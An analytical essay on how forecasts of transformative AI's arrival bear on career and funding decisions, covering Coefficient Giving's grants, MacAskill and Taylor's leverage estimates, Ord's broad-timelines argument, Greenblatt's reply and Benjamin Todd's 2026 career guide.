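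"Not viable" seems too strong even on fairly short timelines. 80,000 Hours gives a 30% chance that transformative AI will not arrive before 2036. If an earlier arrival would make a ten-year campaign worthless, the campaign would keep about 30% of its value, and it would still beat a quick campaign if its success were worth a little over three times as much. If the promises or laws it won survived the arrival of AI, it would need a smaller advantage. An advocate choosing a job therefore has reason to ask when the work would first help animals and whether the benefit could last in a very different economy.

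*On the desperate search for high-stakes action-guidance in TAIxAnimals* recommends a more cautious approach, in which advocates who believe in short timelines make a few small changes now and choose "tripwires", future developments that would make them change more. This resembles the proposal that 80,000 Hours should publish in advance what would make it reverse its strategy. The approach also suits people whose skills are specific to animal work, because they can wait for better evidence before giving up a job. A small field combining AI and animal welfare has begun to produce tests of how AI models treat animals, so some advocates can move towards AI without leaving their cause.

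People in global health have had less advice of this kind. 80,000 Hours has suggested that everyone consider work that produces results sooner, and much global health work already does. A bed net can prevent malaria in the season when a family hangs it up. Founding a charity takes longer to produce results. Ambitious Impact, Coefficient Giving's main partner for starting new charities, launched eight in global health and development in 2025. Coefficient Giving considered it a promising sign that several of its earlier ones had won support from leading charity evaluators after two or three years. Someone who expects transformative AI within five years therefore has more reason to join a charity that already works well than to start one.

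### What Coefficient Giving pays for

Funders affect careers more directly than advisers do because they pay for many of the jobs. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the following amounts.

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
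| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grants gave two reasons for moving quickly. The first was shorter timelines, citing AI's rapid progress, the rise of coding agents and the growth of AI companies' revenue. The second was that many new donors may soon enter the field. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive now is worth more than money they receive in two years.

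Grants have become larger and faster. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute where mathematicians would work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving also encourages organisations to pay higher salaries to attract top people, so some professionals who move into AI safety may take a smaller pay cut than those who moved earlier.

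Coefficient Giving has prepared for transformative AI to come soon without assuming that it will. Claire Zabel, who in autumn 2026 urged individuals to switch to AI safety at once, leads a team that looks for projects that would be especially useful if it did, according to the organisation's page *Claire Zabel*. The other AI teams each cover a subject and hedge across different timelines. The head of AI grants thought most of the work was worth doing even if AI took much longer. Cotton-Barratt had recommended this kind of division in 2015. A large foundation can divide its efforts more easily than one person, who usually has only one career to allocate.

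Coefficient Giving's support for general career advice is much smaller. Its *Going Bigger* (2026) describes the Effective Giving and Careers fund, which has made over 60 grants worth more than $30 million since 2022, including money for global health fundraising, new charities and research. BlueDot alone has raised $71 million, more than twice as much, though it passes some of that on as grants. Comparing the fund with Coefficient Giving's whole AI budget would exaggerate the difference. The AI budget pays for research as well as recruitment, and Coefficient Giving supports global health and farm animal welfare through other programmes, which it also expanded in 2026.

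The fund had nearly three times as much to spend in 2026 as in earlier years, and in March it invited career organisations to apply. The gaps it hoped to fill included coaching for senior professionals, headhunting and programmes for people entering government. In three to five years, it would like its grantees to produce more than 1,000 career changes a year. The plan doesn't mention AI timelines, although another part of Coefficient Giving was hurrying because of AI. This difference could be a sensible hedge, but the fund did not describe it as one.

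### Advisers and employers with the same funder

Coefficient Giving funds 80,000 Hours, Probably Good and High Impact Professionals, as well as many of the employers that 80,000 Hours recommends. It also directs people who want to work on AI safety to 80,000 Hours' job board, which lists vacancies at organisations that Coefficient Giving funds. 80,000 Hours recommends grantmaking in AI safety as a career, and Coefficient Giving is hiring grantmakers. Some of the influential forecasts and career advice of the early 2020s came from people at the foundation, including Cotra and Karnofsky.

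These ties don't show that anyone has told an adviser what to recommend. Probably Good and High Impact Professionals continued to cover a range of causes while taking Coefficient Giving's money, and Successif had turned to AI well before the foundation's spending rose steeply. People who read the same evidence and know one another may also reach the same view without pressure from a funder.

The ties between these organisations make their agreement less informative. If a foundation, an employer and a career adviser all think a job is valuable, a student may count three separate opinions even though the adviser and the employer both relied partly on the foundation's judgement. A surge in AI safety jobs isn't separate evidence that the work is urgent either, because it reflects Coefficient Giving's decision to fund more of them, though that decision may be a good one. An advice organisation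 that thought the foundation was wrong about timelines would also have to say so to one of its major funders.

Arkose advised experienced machine learning specialists who were considering AI safety research, the kind of people Successif had called essential. It spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025, and 78% said the first call had sped up their involvement. Arkose then closed for lack of money, although it had applied to all the major funders and Coefficient Giving doubled its spending on AI safety that year. The funders may have had good reasons to refuse, but a commenter on Arkose's closing announcement regretted that outsiders learn so little about why funders reject grants.

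## Early 2026: which timeline should a career plan aim at?

Lawsen had told people to ask in which year their own work would do the most good. In the first half of 2026, several writers tried to put numbers on that question. The basic method is to ask how much good a plan would do if AI arrived in 2027, say, or in 2035 or 2045, multiply each amount by the probability of that date, and add up the results:

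value of a plan = Σ p(t) × L(t)

Here p(t) is the probability of timeline t, and L(t) is the plan's leverage, or how much good it does if t is correct. Planning for the most likely date ignores L. Someone who thinks AI is twice as likely to arrive around 2035 as around 2028 should still plan mainly for 2028 if their work would do more than twice as much good on the 2028 timeline.

### MacAskill and Taylor's three dates

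In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor compared leverage across three dates for fully automated AI R&D, when AI systems do all the research that produces better AI. The usual argument for focusing on short timelines is that early AI is more neglected, as Cotton-Barratt had argued, and that AI is more likely to take control from humans if it arrives soon. MacAskill and Taylor accept both points but think the argument leaves out a good deal.

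| | Short: by the end of 2027 | Medium: by the end of 2035 | Long: by the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Very likely one of today's leading American companies | Probably the US, perhaps a newer company or a government project; a substantial chance of China | The US and China about equally likely |
| Progress after automation | Very fast, driven mostly by software | Slower | Probably slower still |
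| The world at that point | Much like early 2026, with no binding treaties on transformative AI | Has had about a decade to get used to AI like today's | Has long since built AI into its economy and institutions |

Some work suits only some of these dates. Recruiting school and university students, supporting politicians in junior offices who may later reach senior ones, and building up AI safety research in China all take years to pay off, so they are worth much more if AI comes in 2035 or 2045. China is also more likely to lead in AI by then, which adds to the value of safety research there. If AI comes in 2027, detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are more useful.

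Forethought adds that work for early AI can still help if AI comes late, since it builds a research community that can turn to other problems. But some of the work for late AI has to start now, so people can't put it all off until they know AI is coming late.

### Preventing a takeover and improving what follows

MacAskill and Taylor distinguish two ways of affecting the long-term future. Takeover impact comes from making it less likely that AI takes control from humans. Trajectory impact comes from making the future better if it doesn't, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. A footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives a formula that applies to each timeline separately:

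impact = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding a takeover, and K is the value of the future if humans avoid one, on a scale from 0 (as bad as a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). The subscript b marks the default outcome, and x marks the outcome if people use their resources as well as they can. The left-hand term is takeover impact and the right-hand term is trajectory impact.

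The usual argument for aiming at short timelines leaves out how good the future would be if a takeover were avoided. In the formula, making a takeover one percentage point less likely does twice as much good if K_b, the value of that future, is 0.4 rather than 0.2. So a researcher needs to know both how much they can reduce the risk on each timeline and how well things would go afterwards.

MacAskill and Taylor expect governments to have more time to respond if AI comes later, because progress after automation would probably be slower. Governments could also use AI that people still control to help understand new problems. By 2035 or 2045, the world would have had eight or eighteen more years of science and philosophy than by 2027. But MacAskill and Taylor also think China is more likely to lead if AI comes late, and that a Chinese lead makes extreme concentration of power more likely. The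 world would also spend more years exposed to engineered pandemics and great power war before superintelligent AI could help reduce those dangers.

### Where the 30 to 50% comes from

To weigh these considerations, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated four probabilities for each date. Every estimate assumes no AI takeover and none of the failures in the rows above it.

| Probability of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
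|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Putting people with good enough values in power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or cooperation | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Published product | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

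Extreme concentration of power means fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. "Good enough" values are those that would lead people to a nearly ideal future if they reflected on them well. People could still miss that future by settling on their values too early or by failing to strike bargains with those who hold different ones. MacAskill and Taylor left out any remaining obstacles because they had no strong view on how these would vary with the date.

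Taylor explained her estimate for concentration of power most fully. For 2027, she gave China a 10% chance and the US an 85% chance of gaining a lead large enough to overpower everyone else. She put the risk of extreme concentration at about 50% if China had such a lead and 22% if the US did. The total risk is therefore 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, which leaves the 76% chance of avoiding it shown in the table. For 2035, she considered a Chinese lead three times as likely but lowered the risk under a US lead to 10%, so the total fell slightly. She called her numbers in the other three rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill felt particularly unsure about the last row.

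On Taylor's figures, the future is worth 0.27/0.21, or 1.29 times, as much on medium timelines as on short ones. On MacAskill's, it is worth 0.068/0.044, or 1.54 times, as much. Forethought based its estimate of about 30 to 50% more on these ratios. Forethought also estimates that the future is worth 55 to 90% more on medium timelines than on long ones, but the top of that range looks too high. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, which would lower her ratio from 1.93 to about 1.75, though the future would still be worth the most on medium timelines.

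MacAskill thinks a nearly ideal future is far less likely than Taylor does, mostly because he doubts that enough people with good values would hold power. This difference hardly affects the comparison between dates, which depends only on the ratios. Their ratios are fairly close, but they were working together and MacAskill credits Taylor with one of his arguments, so their agreement isn't strong confirmation.

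The note says that the risk of extreme concentration of power is the main reason the future is worth less on short timelines. Yet the row for that risk raises the value on medium timelines by only 5% in Taylor's column and 8% in MacAskill's, while the last two rows together raise it by about 25% and 47%. Some of that larger increase also reflects concentrated power, since a world run by 100 people passes the test in the top row but may still lack leaders with good values. Even so, most of the 30 to 50% increase comes from the numbers Taylor and MacAskill could explain least.

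MacAskill and Taylor say much of this themselves. They label the work a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. They had expected the future to be worth more on longer timelines, and changed their minds largely because of China. They add that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put short timelines first. They mainly want readers to include the value of the future in the calculation.

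### Different dates for researchers and funders

If the future is worth 30 to 50% more on medium timelines, short timelines have more takeover leverage only for people who could reduce takeover risk by at least that much more on those timelines. For example, a researcher who could lower the risk by one percentage point by 2035 would need to lower it about 1.3 to 1.5 points by 2027. Forethought finds this plausible for researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start immediately. If AI comes in 2027, there will be little time to train anyone else, and skilled people will be scarcer than money.

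Funders face the opposite problem, since it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by 2027. With more time they can start organisations and increase their grants gradually. Slower progress might also give them a long period in which they could pay for any number of human-level AI researchers without having to find or train them. MacAskill and Taylor therefore think funders should aim closer to 2035. Coefficient Giving's hurry later that year is consistent with this, because an organisation that gets its money in 2026 may do its best work years later.

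Longer timelines also give the movement more time to grow. The note puts the movement's past growth at 10 to 25% a year. If that continued, its resources would slightly more than double between 2027 and 2035 at the low rate and grow sixfold at the high rate. But Forethought's range comes from figures for 2015 to 2021, before the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founders were major donors. Governments and other donors would also have more time to act, so the movement's contribution might matter less even as it grew.

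MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend an even later date, such as 2045, to people who work on trajectory impact, mainly because more time to prepare makes AI takeover less likely and so makes a better future more likely. They think the overall risk is lower on longer timelines, even after considering the objection that today's AI may be unusually safe because it learns from human writing, which a later kind might not do.

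This recommendation seems weaker than the one for researchers. Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 80% on short timelines and 95% on long ones (the note gives no figures). Long timelines then have an advantage of only about 19%, so anyone who could improve the future 20% more on short timelines should aim at those. People with good contacts at the leading AI companies could easily be in that position because, according to the note itself, the AI safety community will probably lose influence if governments take over AI projects or the lead moves to China.

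### When the answer flips

A hypothetical example shows how probability and leverage combine. Someone assigns a probability of 0.2 to short timelines, 0.4 to medium ones and the rest to later ones. They could reduce the risk of takeover by 1.5 percentage points if timelines are short and by 1.0 if they are medium. The future is worth 1.4 times as much on medium timelines as on short ones.

Short: 0.2 × 1.5 × 1 = 0.30

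Medium: 0.4 × 1.0 × 1.4 = 0.56

Leverage is higher on short timelines (1.5 against 1.4), but medium timelines score higher overall because they are twice as likely. If the split between the two probabilities changes but their sum stays at 0.6, the answer changes as follows.

| Probability of short | Probability of medium | Short product | Medium product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
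| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.49 |
| 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.435 | 0.434 |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.525 | 0.35 |

Aiming at short timelines becomes the better choice once their probability reaches about 0.29. Using Taylor's ratio of 1.29 instead of 1.4 would lower that threshold to 0.28, and MacAskill's 1.54 would raise it to 0.30, so their disagreement hardly matters here. A person's own ability to help matters much more. For a funder who could reduce the risk by only 0.8 points on short timelines, the threshold would be about 0.38.

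### Ord's case for broad timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March, Ord argued that most people should spread their probabilities widely, rather than hold short or long timelines, because experts persistently disagree. In his view, someone with a narrow range would have to think it very unlikely that equally well-informed people had judged the question better.

Even forecasters known for short timelines give wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive within about a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord read this as a 28% chance during the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% after that. A person who planned only for the next term, because it was the most likely,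 would be preparing for something Kokotajlo thought would probably not happen.

Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. By transformative AI he means systems that could take over the world if their aims were wrong, and that double the pace of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold to mark the date by which work on AI must have had its effect. Some readers complained that the threshold was vague and that its conditions might be met years apart. In July, Ord gave Wiblin the same median (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, 2026) and said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

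Ord thinks governments should do much more to prepare for advanced AI arriving early. But he suspects that people already working on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging against that possibility and started betting on it. That bet could go wrong if AI arrives later, because the world would be different by then. Large language models did not exist in 2017, and by 2035 the leading companies, the underlying technology and the American government may all have changed. China may make its own advanced chips, and mass unemployment may have made voters eager to regulate AI. So Ord advises people to rely less on plans that depend on today's details, and not to give up their principles to please whoever currently runs the leading companies or governments.

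Ord also defends projects that need five years or more, such as founding a field, completing a doctorate, rising through the ranks of government or writing a book. He had once thought it was too late for him to write another book. He reckons a book takes about five years to have a real effect, but he gives transformative AI only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so he now estimates that a book would keep 80% of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI would take five to ten years to produce results, it would remain their best option about half the time.

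The 80% is probably too high, because it is only the chance that the book begins to have an effect before transformative AI arrives, and many books influence people for a decade or more. If AI arrived in year seven, such a book would have had only two years to help. Ord's broader argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, though. He told Wiblin that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value and still be clearly best if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternatives. Few people have an option that much better than their next best, but those who could found a new field might.

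Ord's solution is for the community to have a portfolio, with somebody working on each plausible timeline, so that individuals don't each have to hedge. He thinks people who can achieve something now should keep doing it, and people with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to a senior post over ten years shouldn't give it up because AI might come first. This extends Cotton-Barratt's 2015 view that a movement should prepare for early and late AI at the same time. The advice is hard to act on because someone choosing a job needs to know which parts of the portfolio are short of people, and Ord said he wasn't sure what the current portfolio looked like.

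### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of Ord's essay, including its point that people should consider a wide range of dates. He still thought that most people, or at least most highly capable people, should focus on short timelines, and gave three reasons.

He thinks short timelines have more leverage, partly because they are neglected. It is also easier to design useful work for a world that has changed little, and people tend to think more clearly about problems that are close and concrete. He also thinks early AI is riskier, and that most kinds of work do more good where the risk is higher. His second reason is that early AI is likely enough to matter. He gave a probability of perhaps 25% to full automation of AI R&D within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He also expects most work aimed at early AI to remain useful if AI comes late,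 and thinks work aimed at late AI is less often useful if AI comes early.

Greenblatt's 50% and Ord's 1 in 5 both cover the next five years, but they are for different events. AI could automate AI research some time before it could take over the world or double the pace of science, so Greenblatt and Ord disagree less about dates than these figures suggest.

Greenblatt's best argument may be that the work transfers, because the example above left transfer out. Suppose the person in that example does the work for short timelines, AI comes later, and the work still has a fraction s of the value that work designed for medium timelines would have had. The short plan is then worth 0.30 + 0.56s, which beats the medium plan's 0.56 if s is more than about 0.46, even though medium timelines remain twice as likely. This assumes that the medium plan does no good on short timelines. If it did some, s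 would have to be higher.

Greenblatt also said that such work generally does little harm if AI comes late. A reader of the LessWrong copy of the Forethought essay doubted this, arguing that Anthropic and others justify joining the race by saying that AI could come soon and that they had better be at the forefront to make it safe, and then they push the forefront forward. The reader added that if AI was in fact far off, they will have brought the danger closer. Another reader replied that Greenblatt wasn't talking about people at AI companies, and that those people had no power to make AI go well anyway. The first reader answered that those people might not see it that way, that they keep choosing to work there, and that the same concern applies to anyone who funds these companies to reduce risk.

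The objection matters for career advice because advisers recommend jobs at AI companies, among others. Someone who takes such a job to be useful by 2028 should ask whether they would be glad to have taken it if AI arrived in 2040. The objection doesn't count against most safety research, and Greenblatt had added that people should think about the harm their work could do on longer timelines. Ord also shared Cotton-Barratt's worry about warnings that prove premature.

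Greenblatt was most sympathetic to the counterargument that a large share of work should go towards making the future better, not just preventing disaster, and that such work has more leverage on longer timelines. This is MacAskill and Taylor's position on trajectory impact. Greenblatt didn't agree with either claim at the time, but said he was very uncertain.

### Whether to get a master's degree

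In June, *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) applied Greenblatt's views to the choice between taking a policy job in January 2027 and first spending two years on a master's degree. The degree would make the person 40% more effective until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. By the break-even rule for training, the two options are equal if AI arrives at the end of 2033, since seven years of work without the degree would achieve as much as five years with it (7 = 5 × 1.4).

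According to the post, a career plan should not rely on a single date for AI's arrival, and even a spread of dates is not quite right, because people will make important decisions about AI both before and after it reaches any given level. Greenblatt placed those decisions noticeably later than his dates for automated AI R&D, with 60% of their importance after 2032. The post weighted this distribution by leverage.

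| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Before the weighting, the degree is slightly better. Someone who starts work immediately is present for 60% of the important decisions up to 2036. Someone who gets the degree first misses the first 15% but is 1.4 times as effective for the other 45%, which is equivalent to being present for 63%. The weighting reverses this result, with starting immediately scoring 87 and the degree about 60, because the student spends the years of highest leverage in class.

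The leverage figures came from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving. tlevin called this use of them crude and said they might be totally wrong. But the degree could still come out behind even if the figures were far off. If leverage is equal in all the later years up to 2036, the two options tie when work before 2029 matters only 1.2 times as much per unit of importance. The assumed benefit of the degree is just as important, and a degree that doubled someone's effectiveness would roughly break even on the weighted figures.

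The author was on leave from a master's degree and didn't expect to return, but wasn't telling everyone to avoid study. A degree is a fairly flexible investment if AI doesn't come before 2029. Research designed for late AI is riskier, because the researcher has to guess how people will build that AI, and many others may have joined the field by then. Ord had worried that the AI safety field leaned too far towards early AI, but the author wasn't sure that its current mix of work was far from what these figures implied.

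### Delaney's thirtieth percentile

Oscar Delaney, who had commented on a draft of the January note, thought people had paid far more attention to which timelines are likely than to which ones they could have the most impact in. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists considerations on both sides. Many repeat the arguments above, but a few are new.

The choice of timeline depends partly on how likely a person thinks disaster is. If disaster is unlikely overall, much of the danger may come from AI that arrives unusually early. Suppose disaster has a 20% chance if AI comes in the earliest fifth of possible dates and a 5% chance otherwise. Then half the danger lies in that earliest fifth (0.2 × 20% equals 0.8 × 5%), and someone who mainly wants to prevent disaster should concentrate there. But a person who thinks disaster is almost certain if AI comes soon may do better to work on longer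 timelines, where their work has a better chance of preventing it. So Greenblatt's view that riskier situations offer more leverage probably holds only up to a point.

Delaney also thinks it is easier to switch from a short-timeline plan to a long-timeline one than the reverse, because if timelines turn out to be long, there will be time to make a new plan. He makes an exception for work such as community building, which nobody can rush at the end. One reason to plan for longer timelines is that many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence in ten years. Those who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI also have a reason to prepare for its successors.

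Delaney found it hard to say how these considerations balance out. The case for shorter timelines seemed slightly stronger to him, so he suggested that the field perhaps focus on the 30th percentile, meaning the date by which a person thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. That date is roughly early 2029 on Greenblatt's probabilities for automated AI R&D, and around 2033 on Ord's for transformative AI, if Ord's probability rises evenly between 2031 and 2038. Two people who follow Delaney's advice could therefore aim at dates about four years apart.

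Delaney called the single percentile very simplistic, since in principle people should weigh their impact across all timelines. He also thought that people who agree on the probabilities should still aim at different dates, with staff at leading AI companies and in key government posts focusing on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones. The formula gives the same result, because the two groups have the same p but different values of L.

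Delaney's examples are useful to people who can't decide which timeline to plan for. Policy work inside AI companies can matter even if AI comes very soon, while policy work in China or in middle-sized powers needs longer. Work on American policy matters on almost every timeline, so it is a fairly safe choice for someone who is suited to it and has no firm view on dates. A commenter wanted him to score many kinds of work as high, medium or low on each timeline, then compare the scores with where people were working. Delaney wrote in the post that it would be interesting to know how much effort each timeline was getting, but he had no figures.

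### A first-year student's calculation

*planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, by a first-year university student, applies this kind of reasoning to a choice between two paths. The student could learn machine learning as fast as possible and start on alignment research, or stay at university, build a foundation and perhaps help the field grow. The student supposes that short and medium timelines are equally likely and gives each path made-up units of impact.

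| | Short timelines | Medium timelines | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start research as fast as possible | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Stay and build a foundation | 0 | 50 | 25 |

Staying comes out well ahead, and remains the better choice unless the student is more than about 91% sure of short timelines. The student concluded that the size of the possible impact mattered more than the probability. But that result depends almost entirely on the 50, which assumes that a few more years of preparation make the student 25 times as useful. The threshold would fall to about 78% if preparation made the student ten times as useful, as in Ngo's guess, and to about 62% if it made the student five times as useful. These are still high probabilities for short timelines, so the conclusion holds for someone who can contribute little now. The student told readers to put in their own numbers.

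The student also used timelines to narrow down what to learn. Speaking Chinese seemed useful for international work on AI, but the student had little evidence of any other special talent and thought most skills were learnable, so there were too many options. Short timelines favour whichever skill a person can use soonest, while medium ones favour foundations for learning other skills. The student thought one person could do some of each, whereas Ord preferred to have different people prepare for different timelines. Ord's approach probably suits experienced workers better than first-year students, who can take a machine learning course without leaving university and lose little by waiting to specialise.

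A commenter who worked with analytical people at different career stages thought *planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world* underrated personal fit. The people the commenter remembered as having real impact had been drawn to their fields rather than choosing them by calculation. The commenter also thought that genuine interest protects against burnout and makes up for lost time. If so, the student's table should include interest too, because the path that looks best in the table will produce less than its 5 or 50 if the student can't bear to keep doing it.

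## May 2026: a career guide for three possible timelines

On 26 May 2026 Penguin Random House published a new edition of Benjamin Todd's career guide, *80,000 Hours*, in the United States. The self-published edition had reached about 60,000 readers, and Penguin hoped for about 200,000 within two years, according to *80,000 Hours is coming to bookstores in May* (Bella and 80000_Hours, 2026). People often told the organisation to call the book something like "20,000 Hours" if AGI was only a few years away. It kept the title because readers knew it and because short timelines weren't certain. It also thought a career would still be a person's biggest chance to do good even if the next five to ten years were the crucial period for AI.

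80,000 Hours had focused on AGI for over a year by then, but Todd wrote the book for people interested in any cause. AI affects his advice because timelines influence when a person's work can do the most good, and automation changes which skills employers will pay for.

### Three scenarios

In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview on 7 May, Todd explained his thinking, starting with when AI might be able to do AI research by itself. In February, several people whose forecasting records he rated among the best had told him there might be a 10% chance of this happening in 2026, which shocked him. Jack Clark of Anthropic had put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. Todd estimated that once AI could do this, each leading company could run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers. These researchers would have to share a limited number of chips, but he thought five years of progress in one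 year was plausible.

| Scenario | What happens | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | AI automates AI research within a couple of years; AGI perhaps between 2028 and 2030 | Work that helps soon, by people who are already established |
| Medium | Bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay automated research until the early 2030s | Some years of building career capital, especially for students and recent graduates |
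| Slow | Current methods run out or become too expensive, and progress levels off, possibly for several decades | Longer training and more exploration |

Todd didn't assign probabilities to the three timelines in the interview. He later gave roughly similar scenarios probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% in the October revision of his AGI article.

Todd described one view, close to Greenblatt's, that everybody should act as if the fast scenario were true. The opposing view favours planning for a later scenario. A student who has just started university may not have graduated by 2029, but might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much after ten years of working up through government. Todd concluded that most people should aim a little later than the fast scenario, but that established people can concentrate on it because they have less career capital still to gain.

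He said the best year to aim for is when a person's rising ability to help crosses the falling leverage of AI work. Strictly, impact depends on the product of the two, so it peaks when the percentage growth in ability slows to the rate at which leverage falls. Suppose leverage, weighted by the probability of each date, falls by 15% a year. A graduate whose ability grows tenfold in ten years improves by about 26% a year, and would do 40% more good by aiming five years ahead than by aiming at the present. A senior official who improves by 3% a year would do only about half as much good by waiting five years.

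The tenfold figure describes someone who reaches an influential post, which most people who enter government don't. If the average graduate became only three times as useful in ten years, a gain of about 12% a year, aiming early would be better on these numbers. Graduates therefore need to consider both how likely they are to reach such a post and how much they could do there.

### What changed in the guide

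In *Your Biggest Lever*, another podcast interview with Todd, the presenter of The Cognitive Revolution described the book as fully rewritten, but Bella and 80000_Hours said in their announcement that the overall structure was the same. Three new chapters cover the skills that AI will make valuable, the most pressing AI risks and how to make career decisions. Todd also revised the advice on career capital and job hunting because of AI.

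Some of the changes since 2016 date from after the collapse of FTX, when 80,000 Hours relaunched the online guide. *Announcing the new 80,000 Hours career guide* describes substantially different advice on career capital and new sections on government and organisation-building.

| Chapter | Earlier advice from 80,000 Hours | 2026 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Learn to code | The value of coding is much less clear; learn skills that AI makes more valuable |
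| Pressing problems | AI already ranked first | A separate chapter on AI risks, especially loss of control and concentration of power |
| Jobs that build career capital | Many readers of the 2016 guide chose consulting, software engineering or start-ups | Small, growing organisations come first, and large, well-known employers are a fallback |
| Graduate study | Several years at a top university for technical AI safety researchers | Explore for a year or two first; a master's degree can be more attractive than a doctorate |

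Todd now doubts the value of the famous employers partly because AI can already do much of their junior staff's work, such as preparing slides. 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs best advance your career?*, the online version of the chapter, also shows how much faster people can rise in a growing organisation. In a firm with five juniors to each manager, where managers stay nine years and juniors three, each management post has about a 1 in 3 chance of opening during a junior's stay, so each junior has about a 1 in 15 chance of promotion. If the firm doubles in size every three years, the chance of promotion rises to nearly 1 in 3. This assumes the firm survives and promotes from within, and Todd warns that many small organisations are badly run.

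He especially recommends start-ups that apply existing AI to important problems. He finds jobs at the leading AI companies harder to judge, because they teach a lot about AI but may also speed up the risks.

The chapter also advises against choosing whatever would do the most good in the next year, since most projects take longer to succeed. It says someone who wants to build political support for AI safety should ask how to gain the most support over three to five years. This advice fits the medium scenario better than the fast one.

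### Entering AI safety in three months

Todd told listeners that people can move into AI safety within months, even without a background in AI. He recommended starting with a short period of reading, perhaps with a BlueDot course, and then choosing a broad kind of work, such as operations, communications or research. He then suggested talking to as many people in the field as possible and asking them what to do over the next three months to be in the best position for a particular job. After that, he advised applying for every suitable job and fellowship, and using any spare time to produce work to show employers.

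One of his examples is Elena, a student with a technical degree and little policy experience, who drove to Washington in her summer holidays, slept on a friend's couch and met everyone she could. One meeting led to an internship, and at 21 she was working on pandemic prevention at the White House. Another is Jeffrey Ding, who began translating Chinese articles about AI for a newsletter, which grew to 17,000 subscribers. He is now an assistant professor and has testified to the US Senate.

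Todd selected these people because they succeeded, and he did not say how many people who try the same approach find jobs. He admitted that many of the jobs have a lot of applicants. Successif's experience, with hundreds of people applying for one post, suggests that three months is enough to become a credible applicant but often not to be hired. The recommendations in 80000_Hours (2026), *Benjamin Todd on why we’re updating our career advice for the strangest time in history*, include a fuller set of instructions by the 80,000 Hours adviser Matt Beard.

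For people who receive no offers, Todd suggests spending one or two years learning a useful skill in any field that teaches it well, even if that means working on a different cause. The plan is reasonably safe on medium timelines because they will be more employable afterwards. But on the fastest timelines, two years could be most of the time available.

People can also help without changing jobs by donating, explaining AI to others or building political support for a pause. Todd noticed that many people who considered AI the most pressing problem still donated to charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation. He thought this made sense only if money did unusually little good in AI, and he offered METR as a counterexample. METR had told him it had about 30 excellent projects but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter. More money would let it pay higher salaries and buy more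 computing power. But the example also suggests a shortage of skilled people, which donations may not quickly fix.

### Whether to leave a degree

Bilal Chughtai started a cosmology doctorate because he didn't know what else to do. He doubted that his research would matter much, and living through COVID-19 had made other problems seem more urgent. He left after one week, took a programming job and studied machine learning on the side. After several fellowships, he joined Google DeepMind to study how AI models work internally. 80,000 Hours presents leaving the doctorate as a brave decision that got him into useful work faster than finishing it would have.

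Chughtai's story supports leaving a degree that doesn't lead where the student wants to go. It gives less support to leaving a useful degree because AGI may be close, since the guide doesn't list that among the reasons for his decision. Several years later he applied for doctorates again, this time in machine learning.

The guide says an American doctorate usually takes more than seven years. According to its notes, the median is 7.2 years from the start of any graduate study, but 5.7 from the start of the doctoral programme. A student who began a doctorate in autumn 2026 and took 5.7 years would finish in 2032, too late to help in the fast scenario but possibly in time for the medium one. The guide also cites a survey in which 41% of graduate students had moderate to severe anxiety, compared with 6% of the public. The survey was voluntary, so anxious students may have been more likely to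 answer.

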